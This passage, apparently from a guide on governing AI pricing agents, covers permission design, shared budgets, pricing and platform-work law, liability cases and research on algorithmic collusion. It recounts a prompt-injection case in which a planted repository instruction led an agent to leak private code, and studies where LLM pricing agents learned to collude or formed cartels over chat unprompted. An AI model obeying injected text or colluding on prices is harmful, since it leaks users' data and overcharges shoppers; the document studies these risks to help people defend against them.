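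Another dangerous combination is access to untrusted text, access to private data and a way to send information out. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a case in which a malicious instruction in a public software repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The retailer's agent would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack if it could read suppliers' emails, look up planned promotions and write back to suppliers.

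The simplest defence is a list of permission combinations that no agent may hold. The list should also cover permissions held one after another, because an agent that has read the promotion plans still has them in its context after losing access, and can send them to a supplier an hour later. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa therefore propose that a session keep a record of every kind of access it has had, even after the permission ends, until the company discards the agent's context.

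This rule blocks some legitimate work. An agent that has read both a supplier's email and the promotion plans could not answer the supplier for the rest of the session. The retailer can divide the job instead. One agent reads the emails and fills in a form with an item number and a new cost. Ordinary software then passes only those two numbers to the pricing agent, which never sees the supplier's text. The new cost may still be false, so somebody should check it against the contract.

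Permissions can also combine dangerously when a company splits work among agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations at the design stage. If a purchasing agent can edit costs and acts on messages from the pricing agent, the two together can lower the price floor even though neither can both edit costs and set prices. The retailer should review the permissions of agents that can send each other requests as if they belonged to one agent.

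### Two copies and one budget

Copies of the same agent can together exceed a limit that each of them respects. Suppose the retailer runs one copy for kitchenware and another for garden goods, and together they may commit $10,000 a week to promotions, measured by the profit given up. On Monday morning, both copies read that $10,000 is left, and each then starts a promotion that will cost $8,000. Each promotion passes the check, but the retailer has now committed $16,000, which is $6,000 over the limit.

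The fault arises because time passes between reading the budget and using it. A stricter limit on each copy would not fix this unless the retailer divided the budget in advance, and then one copy might run out while the other still had money. Zhou and Zhang note that one system's guarantee about combined actions holds only if the system decides on requests one at a time. Two copies running in parallel break that assumption unless something puts their requests in order.

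The retailer can do this by making each copy reserve the money before it acts:

```
RESERVE (amount, request number)      as one indivisible step

  if this request number already has a reservation:
      return that reservation
  if amount <= budget left:
      budget left = budget left - amount
      return a new reservation
  REFUSE
```

"Indivisible" means that the database finishes one request before it starts the next, so no copy can read the budget while another is halfway through changing it. The same Monday would then go like this:

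| Step | Result | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchenware copy asks for $8,000 | Reserved | $2,000 |
| Garden copy asks for $8,000 | Refused | $2,000 |
| Garden copy asks for $1,500 for a smaller promotion | Reserved | $500 |
| Kitchenware promotion ends, having cost $7,400 | $600 returned | $1,100 |

The policy check must refuse any promotion without a reservation. Otherwise a faulty copy could skip this step.

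The request number prevents errors when a reply is lost. If the kitchenware copy reserves $8,000 but the confirmation never arrives, it will probably send the request again. Without the number, the database would treat the repeat as a second request and refuse it, although the money was already set aside. A crash is harder to handle. If a copy crashes after reserving money, the system should eventually return the money to the budget, but only after confirming in the price database that the promotion never started. If it relied on a timer alone, it might release money that a live promotion was still using.

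The check's limit on items priced below cost has the same weakness. If 195 items are below cost and two copies of the agent each add five at the same moment, both will count 200 and go ahead, bringing the total to 205. The copies should reserve places under that limit too. Sub-agents must draw on the same budget as the agent that started them, or an agent could get around any limit by starting more sub-agents.

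Reservations reduce the retailer's flexibility, because a copy has to reserve the most its promotion might cost. If the kitchenware promotion had cost only $5,000, the other $3,000 would have gone unused even though the garden copy needed it.

### How tight the permissions should be

Every restriction will sometimes block a change the retailer would have wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging authorization systems by their wrongful refusals, delay and burden on users, as well as the attacks they prevent.

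For a pricing agent, a wrongful refusal usually costs little, because the old price stays in place only until the next change six hours later. If the check wrongly refuses 1% of the agent's changes, or 800 a day, and each refusal loses 50 cents of profit, the total loss is $400 a day. In the earlier example, wrongly pricing 2,000 items at $20 lost $120,000 in an hour, as much as 300 days of wrongful refusals. Tight permissions are therefore worth having here. They are harder to justify for an agent with open-ended work, such as finding out why sales have fallen, because nobody can list in advance which records it will need.

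The retailer should still count the refusals and investigate repeated ones, before staff bypass a rule by giving the agent a login with more permissions.

The Progent experiments compared permissions that stay fixed with permissions that change during a task. With rules fixed at the start of each task, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of cases. When the system could update the rules and accepted every update, the rate fell to 1.0% and the agents completed more tasks. Only 6% of the updates added permissions, and the rest left the rules unchanged or tightened them as the agent learned more about its task. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

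Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would go further and charge for extra permissions. Their agent starts with a few permissions, borrows others for a limited time and pays from a budget that refills slowly. Borrowing costs more if the permission is powerful or the agent has asked repeatedly. In their example, a coding agent that first reads the code and then borrows write access for six minutes spends 93 units. Borrowing read and write access for 20 minutes from the start would cost 240. They chose these numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested it on a real agent. The labelling experiment suggests that visible costs alone mostly lead a model to try the weaker tools first and then use the powerful one anyway.

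Fixed permissions suit the retailer's agent because its daily work hardly varies and fixed rules are easier to test. Ortiz can handle exceptions with temporary permissions. If she wants to clear 300 discontinued items at half their cost, she can permit lower prices for those items until midnight on Sunday, when the permission expires automatically. If she grants the same exception most weeks, she should consider writing it into the mandate.

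## Meeting legal rules on prices and allocation

An agent can break the law while respecting every permission and limit that protects the retailer from ruinous mistakes. Suppose the retailer also sells the kettle in Germany for €54, and its website adds a discount label whenever the price falls. Ten days ago the agent charged €49 for one afternoon. Today it cuts the price to €48.60, and the website advertises "10% off". Since May 2022, EU law has required sellers to measure an advertised price cut from the lowest price of the previous 30 days, so the true reduction is under 1%. The agent only lowered a price, and its objective, profit, takes no account of consumer law.

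Legal rules belong in the policy check, as far as a program can apply them. If the retailer instead subtracted expected fines from the profit that the agent maximises, the agent would break the law whenever it stood to gain more than the expected fine. With a $1,000 fine and one chance in 1,000 of getting caught, the expected fine would be $1.

### Which rules a program can check

A program can apply a rule in advance if the rule depends on facts the program can look up. Scotland's minimum price for alcohol is 65 pence a unit, so a bottle containing ten units can't sell for less than £6.50. In June 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on a bill that would stop grocery stores from raising an item's price more than once in 24 hours. The retailer's policy check already looks up each item's recent prices, so adding this rule would take only one more line. Other rules depend on where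 a price came from or on its effects across many customers.

| Rule | What the check must know | Can a program apply it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland's minimum alcohol price | Strength and volume of the drink | Yes |
| One grocery price rise in 24 hours (New York City proposal) | The last day's prices | Yes |
| California's 10% cap in an emergency | The price before the emergency and the area it covers | Mostly, but a person should confirm any claim of higher costs |
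| Bans on using personal data to set prices | Which data the agent used | Only by checking the data, because the price itself looks normal |
| New York State's ban on "unconscionably excessive" emergency prices | How a court would see the price | No, but the retailer can set a stricter number of its own |
| Laws against discrimination | Results for different groups over months | No |
| EU rule that a person must decide to suspend a platform worker | Whether a person made the decision | It can only block the suspension until someone has decided |

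Discrimination is especially hard to detect by reviewing one change at a time. In 2016, Bloomberg found that Amazon's same-day delivery excluded predominantly Black neighbourhoods in several US cities. In Boston, it served the districts around Roxbury but not Roxbury itself. Amazon said it had chosen areas by factors such as the number of Prime members and did not use race. It later extended the service to Roxbury. No one could have seen the pattern from a single delivery, so when the retailer periodically reviews its agent's overall results, it should compare delivery times between neighbourhoods.

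### Prices based on personal data

Several US states and cities have recently restricted surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses data about a particular shopper, such as browsing history or location, to set the price that shopper sees. As Skadden (2026), a law firm, explains, this differs from an ordinary sale or a surge price, which changes the price for everyone. The position in early December 2026 was:

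| Law | What it covers | Status | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State disclosure act | Most goods and services | In force since 10 November 2025 | $1,000 per violation |
| Maryland | Food sold by large stores and delivery services | In force since 1 October 2026 | $10,000, then $25,000 for repeat violations |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services | From 1 July 2027 | Confirm with counsel |
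| New Jersey | Groceries and many household goods | From 1 August 2027 | $10,000, then $20,000 |
| Seattle | Large grocery retailers | Signed in October 2026 | Confirm with counsel |
| New York City | Most goods and services | Passed on 12 November 2026, takes effect a year after becoming law | $1,000 per violation |
| New York State ban | Most goods and services | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor | $5,000, then $20,000, or the profit if greater |

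New York's disclosure act allows personalised prices if the seller clearly displays the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A program can check for the sentence, but it must first determine whether personal data influenced the price. Connecticut will ban personalised pricing by retailers and delivery services. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, other businesses that use it online there will generally have to tell shoppers that their data raised the price.

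Maryland's law forbids delivery services and food stores of at least 15,000 square feet from using a shopper's data to charge that shopper more for untaxed food. The state must give a business 45 days to correct a violation before taking action, and customers can't sue under the law.

New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act will allow private lawsuits, including class actions, and a court can triple the damages if the seller acted wilfully. According to Skadden, the state's attorney general can seek actual damages or $50,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries* (2026) notes that the law's definition of "groceries" includes paper goods, household cleaners, beauty products and pet food, so a retailer could fall under the law without selling any food.

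New Jersey will let sellers charge customers different prices to reflect reasonable differences in the cost of serving them, but only if the price changes no more than once in 24 hours. If the retailer wants to use this exception, the policy check must limit the agent to one price change every 24 hours, instead of four, on the affected items.

Seattle's council passed its ban by seven votes to two, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle City Council passes ban on AI grocery 'surveillance pricing'*. New York City's council then passed its own bill by 44 votes to five, and the mayor has said he will sign it. The bill was still awaiting his signature in early December, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), but under the city's charter it becomes law after 30 days unless he vetoes it.

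The city's bill still allows many discounts, but restricts the data behind them. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) explains that a shop may base a discount on a customer's past purchases there, but may not combine that history with browsing data or profiles bought from other companies, even to offer a lower price. A language-model agent with access to both sets of data could easily combine them without being asked, so the retailer should give it access to only one.

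Customers will also have a right to ask which personal data the seller considered in setting a price, and how it considered them. The retailer could answer from its record of each price change, which lists the data used.

#### New York State's own ban

New York State's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act on 4 June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. She has until 31 December to act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Supporters worry that she could weaken the bill even if she signs it, because New York governors can negotiate amendments after a bill passes (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026). If the bill becomes law, it will take effect 180 days later and replace the current disclosure rule with a ban on personalized pricing.

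The bill would affect the retailer even if its agent never uses personal data. A company whose algorithm changes prices more than once a day would have to disclose this, along with how often prices may change and what conditions affect them. At four changes a day, the retailer would have to make these disclosures.

Business groups object that the bill would end useful discounts. In WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive* (2026), the head of the state's food industry association says his members would stop offering loyalty programmes because the wording is unclear. The attorney general's office replies that most programmes could continue. In a memo to lawmakers, it says businesses could offer coupons for items a family often buys, but not discounts to persuade a customer to buy what is already in the basket. An agent that maximises sales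 could easily learn to offer the prohibited discounts on its own.

There is little public evidence of how widely companies use surveillance pricing. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine companies, including Walmart, Target and Uber, to explain how they use personal data in setting prices. Courts may strike down parts of the new laws. A federal judge has already blocked New York's ban on rent-setting software, treating price recommendations as commercial speech, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects a similar challenge to the city's bill.

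### When the agent starts using location

Suppose a developer gives the retailer's agent a new input, the distance from each shopper's phone to the nearest rival shop, and lets it set a separate price for shoppers who are far from any rival. Of the 100 people who buy the kettle each day at $54, half are in that group. The agent raises their price to $59.40, and 48 of the 50 still buy. Daily profit from the group rises from $700 to $931.20.

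The existing policy check allows the change because the increase is exactly 10% and the new price of $59.40 is below the $64.80 ceiling. The agent has also followed its objective.

The new input triggers different rules in different places:

- In New York State, the retailer must display the disclosure sentence now. If five of the 48 buyers are New Yorkers and each sale counts as a violation, a missing notice could cost up to $5,000 a day, to gain $231.20.
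- In Connecticut, the price will probably be illegal from July 2027, unless an exception applies.
- In New Jersey, the kettle falls outside the law, but the same method applied to washing-up liquid or dog food will be illegal from August 2027. The governor's office at the State of New Jersey names location among the data that sellers may not use in this way.
- Seattle's ordinance also names location, but covers only large grocers. Maryland's law does not apply to kettles.
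- In New York City, the result will depend on the purpose. The bill's definition of personal data leaves out some location data used to measure supply, demand or market conditions.
- In the EU, a seller must tell consumers when it has personalised a price through automated decision-making.

The New York City exemption shows why a program can't settle every case. Given the same figures, the retailer might say that it is measuring local competition, while the city might say that the retailer is charging people more because they have nowhere else to go. A lawyer should decide whether the agent may use location before anyone gives it that data.

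Two new lines in the policy check would then enforce that decision:

```
REFUSE if the agent received any data not on the approved list
REFUSE if the price would apply to only some customers,
       unless it belongs to an approved discount
```

The first line catches the phone data, as long as the check reads the data service's log instead of asking the agent what it used. The second catches the separate price even if the log is wrong. A simpler safeguard is a price database that holds only one price per item, so the agent has nowhere to store a personalised price. The retailer had this safeguard until the developer added a second price.

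An approved list has to cover substitutes for location too. The agent needs to know where demand is to divide stock among the warehouses, but customers' postcodes would also reveal their locations. The retailer can instead give it the number of orders in each region, without names or addresses. To catch what the list misses, the retailer can have two test shoppers in different places request the same item at the same moment. If the prices differ, someone should find out why.

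*NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation in which a television cost $499 on Target's shopping app inside a store and $599 in the car park. Smalley reports that California prosecutors accused Target of the opposite, showing lower prices in the car park than in the store, in a lawsuit that Target settled for $5 million in 2022. In both accounts the price depended on the shopper's location, which a test with two phones would have revealed within minutes.

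### Price limits in an emergency

Raising prices when demand jumps, as a pricing agent does, can be a crime after an earthquake or a hurricane. Most US states limit price rises during an emergency, and California's rule is precise enough for a program to apply. For 30 days after officials declare an emergency, and longer if they extend it, sellers of emergency supplies and many other goods can't charge more than 10% above the price just before the declaration. A seller whose costs have risen may pass on the increase plus its usual markup. Violations can bring up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $10,000.

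The retailer's ordinary price ceiling is too high for California's emergency pricing rule. The mandate lets the agent charge up to $24 for a pack of batteries that normally costs $20, but the legal maximum in an emergency is $22. The agent could exceed that maximum on the second day while staying within its limit on daily price changes.

To prevent this, the policy check also needs an up-to-date list of declared emergencies and a saved copy of each price from just before the declaration. The saved copy is necessary because the system may raise the recorded "regular price" during the emergency. Applying the cap to all customers would cost the retailer some profit outside the affected counties, but it would be simpler because the agent would not need to work out where each customer lives.

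New York bans "unconscionably excessive" prices for essential goods when an emergency disrupts the market. The statute doesn't define this as a percentage, but a company can still set a numeric limit in its software. In 2014, Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to cap its emergency fares based on its prices over the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices from different days. The retailer could also apply California's 10% cap in New York, which would not guarantee compliance but would prevent the increases most likely to draw a prosecutor's attention.

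### Decisions about people

EU law rarely requires a person to review the price of ordinary consumer goods, but it is much stricter when software makes decisions about people, as an agent may do when it allocates work, credit or insurance.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission proposed rewording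 Article 22 in November 2025, so a company should check the current text before relying on these exceptions.

Unlike a price that applies to everyone, a personalised price might be a decision about a person, but an extra $5.40 for a kettle is unlikely to count as a significant effect. An example of a significant effect in guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities is a price so high that it effectively bars someone from a good or service.

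A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the deactivation of drivers suspected of fraud, but the Amsterdam appeal court found in April 2023 that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic. Reviewers who approve requests without reading them would probably fail the same test.

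#### Platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who get work through an app, such as couriers and drivers, whether or not they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Companies must follow each country's version, and usually some countries miss such deadlines.

Under the directive, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does the worker equal harm. Workers can ask for an explanation of other important decisions that software makes or supports, and can have a person review those decisions. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. At least every two years, it must also assess the effects of its automated systems, using enough trained staff with the power to override those systems.

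Suppose the retailer starts using self-employed couriers in France, books them through an app and lets its agent divide the deliveries. The agent cannot lawfully suspend a courier on its own, whatever permissions, limits or policy checks are in place. It may propose a suspension, but a person must review the case and approve the suspension before it takes effect. If the agent proposes 40 suspensions a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the retailer needs ten hours of staff time a day.

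The agent could do the same harm without suspending anyone. If it learns that one courier is slow on stairs and stops offering him work, he loses his income even though his account stays open. The directive's wording on equal harm probably covers this, but a check for suspensions alone would miss it. The retailer should count the offers each courier receives and have a person review the case when that number falls sharply.

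#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. Most pricing and stock agents are not on the list:

| What the agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Sets retail prices | No |
| Divides stock among warehouses | No |
| Adds or removes computing capacity | Usually not, unless it is a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Prices life or health insurance for individuals | Yes |
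| Prices car or home insurance | No |
| Assesses people's creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect fraud |
| Assigns work using people's behaviour or personal traits | Yes |
| Sends each delivery to the nearest free driver | Probably not, unless it also rates drivers |
| Dispatches ambulances | Yes |

A repricing tool that only follows rules written by people may not count as an AI system under the Act. The GDPR makes no such distinction, so a simple formula that uses personal data to refuse someone work can still fall under Article 22.

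People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. The company using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, who can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The company must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell workers before using such a system on them. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so an agent could assign thousands of shifts a day if a qualified person watched it and could intervene.

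These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table. A company relying on the later date should confirm it in the Act's current text. The delay does not affect the GDPR or the Platform Work Directive.

### Who answers for the result

The company that deploys an agent is usually responsible to its customers for what the agent does. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

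In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, after finding that it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot's wrong answer had included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

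Moffatt is a small-claims tribunal decision, so it does not bind other courts, and it concerned false information about a fare, not a price that software had set by mistake. But under its reasoning, a retailer is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its agent. The contract is also likely to be valid, because almost every US state has adopted a model law under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did.

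#### When the price is obviously wrong

A seller can sometimes refuse to honor a mistaken price if the buyer knew about the mistake. In 2003, the Singapore online shop Digilandmall offered laser printers worth S$3,854 each for S$66 after an employee uploaded the wrong figure. Six buyers who had ordered 1,606 printers between them sued when the shop refused to deliver. They lost because the courts found they had known the price was an error.

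The question is harder when software does the buying or selling, because a program does not know anything in the ordinary sense. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program could not find enough market data. The normal rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

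On 19 April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut its exchange off from outside prices. Its system then wrongly treated two customers as short of funds and sold their bitcoin to buy ether at the best price available, which was a fallback price set by another customer, B2C2. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, even though completed trades were irreversible under its terms.

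The court held, by four judges to one, that Quoine had broken its contract. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, because the program could only do what he had written. He had not known that anyone would accept his fallback price only by mistake, and he had not set out to exploit such a mistake. The dissenting judge would have let Quoine undo the trades, because any reasonable trader who saw them would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

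The majority's approach suits programs that follow fixed instructions. It is less clear whose knowledge would count if a learned optimiser or a language model chose the price, because nobody wrote that price into the program or foresaw when the agent would charge it. Courts elsewhere may also prefer the dissent.

A person who orders one kettle from the retailer at $48.60 has a strong claim to it because the price looks like a normal sale, while someone who orders 500 at $5.25 has a much weaker claim. A buyer who programs a bot to search for pricing errors would probably have a weaker case than B2C2, whose programmer had no such plan. The retailer should state in its terms that a sale becomes binding only when it ships the goods, which gives it time to cancel.

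#### What the vendor owes

A firm that buys its pricing agent from a software company remains responsible to its customers, but the vendor may be liable too. New York City's bill exempts vendors from its surveillance pricing rules unless they recklessly disregard a client's violations, according to Fox Rothschild's *NYC Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning a party that legally acts for another.

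Under a new EU directive, software makers will be liable for defective products sold from 9 December 2026. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data suffered by individuals, so it won't help a retailer that lost money on wrong prices.

The retailer's claim against its vendor therefore depends mainly on their contract, and many software contracts cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. Under such a cap, if the retailer pays $12,000 a year for its agent and a fault costs it $120,000 in an hour, it could recover at most a tenth of the loss. Before signing, the retailer should ask for a higher cap, access to the agent's logs, and notice before the vendor adds a new input such as location.

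## Preventing collusion between pricing agents

Pricing agents from different companies can keep prices high even when each one follows every rule its owner has set. They can do this through tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing on a price as an ordinary cartel would. Each seller keeps its price high because it has learned that the others will retaliate if it cuts it.

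### Why neither agent cuts its price

Suppose the retailer sells a toaster that costs it $40, and only one rival sells the same model. For simplicity, each can charge either $50 or $55.

| Retailer's price | Rival's price | Retailer's daily sales | Retailer's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | 100 | $1,000 |
| $55 | $55 | 75 | $1,125 |
| $50 | $55 | 125 | $1,250 |
| $55 | $50 | 50 | $750 |

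The rival has the same costs and faces the same choice. On any single day, a seller earns more by charging $50 than $55, whatever the other seller does. Two agents that maximize only that day's profit will both charge $50, the competitive price, and earn $1,000 each. Both would earn more if they both charged $55, but either could then gain $125 by undercutting the other.

Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose each agent charges $55 until the other cuts its price, and then charges $50 for good. An agent that undercuts gains $125 on the first day and loses $125 on every later day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit tomorrow. Keppo and colleagues show that two sellers can sustain the high price if, for both of them:

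**δ ≥ (U − H) / (U − C)**

U is the profit from undercutting, H the profit when both charge the high price, and C the profit when both compete. For the toaster, the result is (1,250 − 1,125) / (1,250 − 1,000), or 0.5. Keeping the high price is therefore worthwhile if a company values a dollar tomorrow at 50 cents or more today, and most companies value it at nearly the full dollar. The punishment doesn't have to last forever, since two days at $50 would cost the undercutter $250, twice what it gained.

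Retaliation works only if the rival notices the cut. If it notices with probability r, the condition becomes:

**δ ≥ (U − H) / (U − H + r(H − C))**

If the rival has a one-in-five chance of detecting a price cut, the toaster's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Fast repricing lowers the threshold. If both agents check prices every six hours, an undercutter earns only about $31 in extra profit, a quarter of a day's worth, before the rival responds. Online prices are public and agents reprice quickly, and both conditions favour high prices.

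The formula shows when high prices can last, but not whether agents will reach them, since charging $50 forever is also stable. If agents try to raise the price from $50 to $55, the retailer's policy check will automatically allow it, because the increase is no more than 10% and the new price is below the $60 ceiling.

### Learning algorithms and German petrol stations

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave the first clear demonstration that pricing programs could learn to collude unaided. Their programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price, given the sellers' recent prices, and updates one entry after each round.

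Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, in which the programs faced the same opponents until their behaviour settled. Prices typically ended somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old price. With three or four sellers, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

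The punishment matters because high prices alone don't prove collusion. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, programs without memory restricted their output even more than programs with memory. A program can't punish a price cut it can't remember, so the programs without memory may have failed to learn what was best for them.

The agents took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At the retailer's four price changes a day, 200,000 rounds would take 137 years, although Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise much earlier.

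German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) did not know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how the stations priced. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. This pattern fits tacit collusion, but the researchers could not examine the software to see whether it had learned to punish price cuts.

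### Language models get there faster

A language model can set prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two firms separate pricing agents, mainly running on GPT-4. Each agent received its costs, past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. It was not told how demand responded to price or that its competitor was a program. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

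Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. One version warned the agent against actions that "undermine profitability". The other suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and said that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level under both versions. Under the first version, the firms' combined profits came close to what a single owner of both would have earned.

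To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced the agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than in the original runs, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. The main results also held with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

The effect varies between models. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Average prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs under the first version of the instructions and in 29% under the second. Prices exceeded the monopoly price in only about 5% of runs under the first version.

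### Which differences between agents matter

In most of these experiments, both sellers used the same model with the same goal and the same data. Keppo and colleagues changed one of these at a time. In their simulated market, an item cost $1 to supply, the competitive price for two sellers was $1.47, and a single owner would have charged $1.92. They ran each pairing ten times with an open DeepSeek model, and ran some of the pairings another five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

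| The two sellers | Price against the competitive level, DeepSeek | The same, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both value future profit | +22% | +57% |
| Both care only about the current round | about 0% | −29% |
| One values future profit, the other doesn't | +10% | +36% |
| One can't see the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| One model has less than half the other's size | +21% | not tested |
| A language model against Q-learning | +2% to +8%, never settled | not tested |

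Different goals or unequal data removed more than half of the price increase with the DeepSeek model, but still left prices 36% to 42% too high with GPT-5-mini. Keppo and colleagues call collusion between agents fragile, but it looks much less fragile in the results from GPT-5-mini, the newer model.

A difference in size barely mattered because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

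More sellers should make collusion harder, and larger groups of agents did take longer to settle on a price. Two agents took 195 rounds on average, four took 542, and five never settled within 1,000 rounds. But three agents charged $2.00, the price a single owner of all three sellers would have chosen. Keppo and colleagues report that four agents priced only 11% above the competitive level, but they used the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates that the competitive price for four sellers in the same kind of market is $1.33. The four agents charged $1.63, about 23% more, so by this measure they colluded about as strongly as two agents did.

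Lee tested whether sellers collude less when they buy their models from different companies. Four sellers used the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. Lee scored profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

When all four sellers used the same model, the average score was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's score was negative because the sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed.

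Mixing models made no significant difference to competition on average. A market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers scored 0.73, where a higher score means less competition. That was well above the 0.48 average for the two models on their own. Gemini opened at $3.00 in every run, and prices then settled higher than they would have without it. Only the market with all four models was clearly more competitive, with a score of 0.02. Avoiding a rival's software vendor could therefore reduce or increase competition, depending on which models the companies use.

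Gemini raised the price when it sold alongside DeepSeek, but DeepSeek took more of the profit. On average, Gemini charged $1.85 and DeepSeek charged $1.79. Lee points out that an authority looking for the firm that profited most might find one that never raised its price.

### Would it survive in a real market?

Some researchers doubt that Q-learning could collude outside a laboratory. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that it learns to do so too slowly to matter to a firm, and that the experiments commit competitors to using the same algorithm. Fish and colleagues accept that slow training and easy exploitation by competitors were barriers for the older programs, but reply that language models avoid the long training and can perform well in many environments. Their results held when demand changed randomly, when the firms' products differed, and when different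 algorithms were paired.

Lee's results give the sceptics another argument. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. These high prices seem to have lasted mainly because the agents stopped reacting, rather than because the threat of punishment deterred undercutting. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price froze at $3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. A human rival would soon notice such an agent and take its customers.

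But shoppers pay the high price whatever the reason for it, and the petrol study suggests that prices can stay up in a real market for years. The laboratory markets have a few sellers, one product each, visible prices and no newcomers, much like two petrol stations on the same road. The same result is much less likely for an item that 30 online shops sell. The retailer should therefore worry most about items with two to four sellers. Nobody has yet published field evidence on language-model agents that would settle the question.

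Collusion becomes easier if the agents can talk. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes an auction simulation in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels without being told to. Agents have also formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses.

### Instructions, penalties and audits

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to collude, but researchers disagree about whether this works. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini such an instruction, the prices set by two sellers that valued future profit fell from 57% above the competitive price to 29% below it, close to cost. When Garra told agents that the market was monitored, their average price fell from 0.57 to 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Prices in most runs still stayed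 above the competitive level.

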